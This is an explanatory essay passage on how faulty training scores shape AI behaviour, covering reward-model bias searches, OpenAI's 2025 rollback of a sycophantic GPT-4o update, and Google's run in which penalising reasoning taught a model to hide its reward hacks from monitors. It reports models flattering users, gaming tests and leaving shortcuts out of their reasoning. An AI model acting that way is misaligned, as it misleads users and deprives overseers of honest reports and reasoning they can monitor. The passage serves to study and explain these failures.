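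In the safety part, the clearest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which always went with the same label. This may not be a shortcut, because refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request. The search can find that apologies and labels go together, but a person has to decide whether they should. Because the work involved no reward model, the results show what one could learn from such data, not what any has learned.

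In the part on following precise instructions, the search tried 95 candidates and kept none. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that there may have been no surface pattern, or there may have been one that their programs couldn't express. A short program can count headers or look for the word "sorry", but it can't tell whether an answer is vague or a compliment is sincere, so UNMASK would probably miss at least two of the five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

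In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) avoid this limit by having a language model describe possible biases in ordinary words and refine them. They directly tested the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues had used in their training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues report that it favoured ten of 17 candidate features that an LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

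A search like this can find biases that no short program could describe, but it counts a feature as a fault only if the LLM judge marks it down. If the judge and the reward model both score flattery too highly, the search will miss that bias.

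## GPT-4o and Gemini 4 Argon: training a model on a faulty score

A model trained on a score produces more of whatever scores well, much as Comcast's call-centre agents learned the words that earned points. OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which this went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. Google described its case, a small training run, in October 2026 alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon.

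### What OpenAI changed

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, which it calls reward signals. They cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

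An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. A user is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for an opinion. The model could write a candid answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main score | User-rating score | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total, even though neither score has become less accurate. OpenAI hasn't published the weighting it actually used.

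*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading the advice doesn't yet know how the restaurant will do.

### What the tests and the testers found

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

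That result was much weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added to training. If the training worked at all, those ratings should have held up or improved, whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers there were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

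OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off in its behaviour. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

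How much weight an impression like that deserves depends on how many of the alarms are false, as with the callers that Budapest Bank's software flagged. Suppose ten of every hundred updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about eight of the bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones. Then eight of the 35 updates that worry them, or 23%, are bad. That is more than double the 10% rate among all updates, but most of those 35 updates are still fine. OpenAI couldn't have estimated these rates well from its own record, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

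A 23% risk would justify spending a few days finding out what felt wrong, but not scrapping the update. The testers could have saved the conversations that bothered them, run the same prompts through the old version, and compared the answers without knowing which version produced them. They could also have used counterfactual pairs, for example by asking the model to comment on an essay the user claims to have written, and then on the same essay attributed to a stranger. If the model praised the essay more when the user claimed to have written it, the testers would have had a measurement to support their vague impression.

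### Who noticed, and what OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

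OpenAI doesn't credit the discovery to a particular person or test. User feedback evidently helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. A thumbs-up records whether one answer pleased one user, but someone who has used the model all weekend and had every idea praised has seen a pattern that a single rating can't show.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This last commitment matters most because it is the only one that directly addresses the decision OpenAI got wrong. A sycophancy test should catch another flattering model, but it will probably miss other kinds of faults.

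Testing for sycophancy is also difficult. The language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied picked the flattering answer far more often than people did, so a developer who used one to grade a sycophancy test would first have to check it for the same bias.

The problem persisted after the update, and in 2026 Fein and colleagues found a bias towards sycophancy in leading reward models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to a later New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Reports like Hill's show that the harm can be serious, but they can't show how common it is or how much of it comes from the way developers use ratings in training.

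### Google's accidental penalty

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal the shortcut. In OpenAI's earlier research on monitoring, models often stated their plans to subvert a task openly, with phrases like "Let's hack", and a second language model could read the reasoning and flag it. But the same research found that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

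Google ran into this when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to what a model wrote in its reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing small run that was "not part of any production model", so the figures don't describe Argon's own training.

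| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% and 26% are relative changes, while the figures in the bottom row are shares of all hacks. Someone who tracked only the terms would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. Google found otherwise because it also examined the solutions.

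If we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent and 89 were open, compared with about 46 silent and 80 open at the end. Silent hacks therefore roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%.

That 10% is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. Perhaps the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote less about each one, or switched to words that weren't on Google's list. Like any lexical trigger, a count of terms depends on exact wording, so a model that writes "use the known values" instead of "hack" lowers the count without hiding anything from a careful reader. The rise in silent hacks is therefore more worrying than the fall in hacking-related terms.

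### Why a penalty on reasoning teaches silence

Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 60% of the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and each pass earns one point. Honest work then averages 0.6 and a shortcut averages 0.9, whether or not the model mentions it. If we subtract half a point whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut it mentions averages 0.4, which is worse than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still averages 0.9. The penalty discourages open shortcuts and may make some attempts honest, but the model now scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

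Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in ordinary training, without such penalties, the reasoning affects the score only through the final answer. It can therefore contain things that the model would lose points for showing in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises developers not to train written reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, because an audience would give companies a motive to tidy it up.

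This seems to conflict with a proposal in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) that developers penalise the process as well as the outcome. The paper examined shortcuts on hard science questions, where the usual score depends only on the final answer. With such a score, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and giving up scores nothing, so guessing is always better than giving up. The paper conjectures that training on this kind of score causes the shortcuts.

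The two positions are easier to reconcile if "process" means what the model does or submits. A developer can penalise a model for editing the test file because the edit leaves evidence outside the reasoning. The science questions are harder because most of the evidence is in the working. The paper's prompt asks for the working as part of the answer, so a grader could mark that without marking the private reasoning. But a model could still guess the answer and then write a plausible derivation for it.

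Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't fix the score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in simple text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Leading models earned a high reward while doing worse on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safe one.

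Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's run is a reason to ask, about any such improvement, whether the testers examined the work itself or only what the models wrote about it.

### What each incident proves about cause

OpenAI's score rewarded answers that pleased people, and anyone who used ChatGPT could see the resulting fault. Google's penalty discouraged disclosure, so the model left evidence out of its reasoning. Ordinary use wouldn't have revealed this, since a user who receives a working program has no reason to suspect that a sentence is missing from the reasoning.

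The evidence about what caused the sycophancy is fairly thin. OpenAI reversed the whole update at once, so the rollback can't show which part was responsible. The update had changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. To separate the effects of just those three, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for each combination, and measure the sycophancy of each. It reports no such experiment in its May post, which is suitably cautious in saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" amplifying the shift.

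Outsiders could only suggest other plausible causes. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had updated the system prompt as well as the model. It also suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. A developer could test this by having strangers rate the same answers and training a second model on their ratings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem. The second account is good, but engineers investigating an outage can often reproduce the fault, and OpenAI did not publish what outsiders would need to test its explanation.

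Google has better evidence because it also did a similar run without "thought visibility", which presumably means that the scorer couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions in the other run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hack-like solutions, since models often learn to hack during reinforcement learning anyway.

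The comparison was necessary because silent hacking can have other causes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports models that learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. These models were penalised for drifting too far from their original behaviour, but not for mentioning a hack.

Grading the reasoning also doesn't always have a measurable effect. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. The penalty in Google's run may have been stronger or targeted hacking more directly. Google's result shows that such a penalty can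 train a model to leave its hacking out of its reasoning, but one small run can't show how often this happens.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several similar accidents at a third company ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood, a safety research group, warns that such training can also mislead later investigations. If a model has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, a researcher may mistake its misbehaviour for an honest error.

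All three companies hold the training records, so outsiders mostly have to assess what the companies choose to publish. That can still be useful. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's arguments about its own accident, and the reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But such a reviewer can't check how the company labelled a few hundred randomly chosen conversations. For Google's figures, that check would mean having people read a sample of solutions with the reasoning hidden, decide which were hacks, and only then see whether the reasoning mentioned the hacks.

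Outsiders with enough computing power can also repeat the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment*, which used only openly available models, training tasks and software. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a way to measure how strongly each training pressure makes a trait more common. A method like this might show how much of the flattery in the April update came from the thumbs-up button, but only OpenAI has the data to try it.
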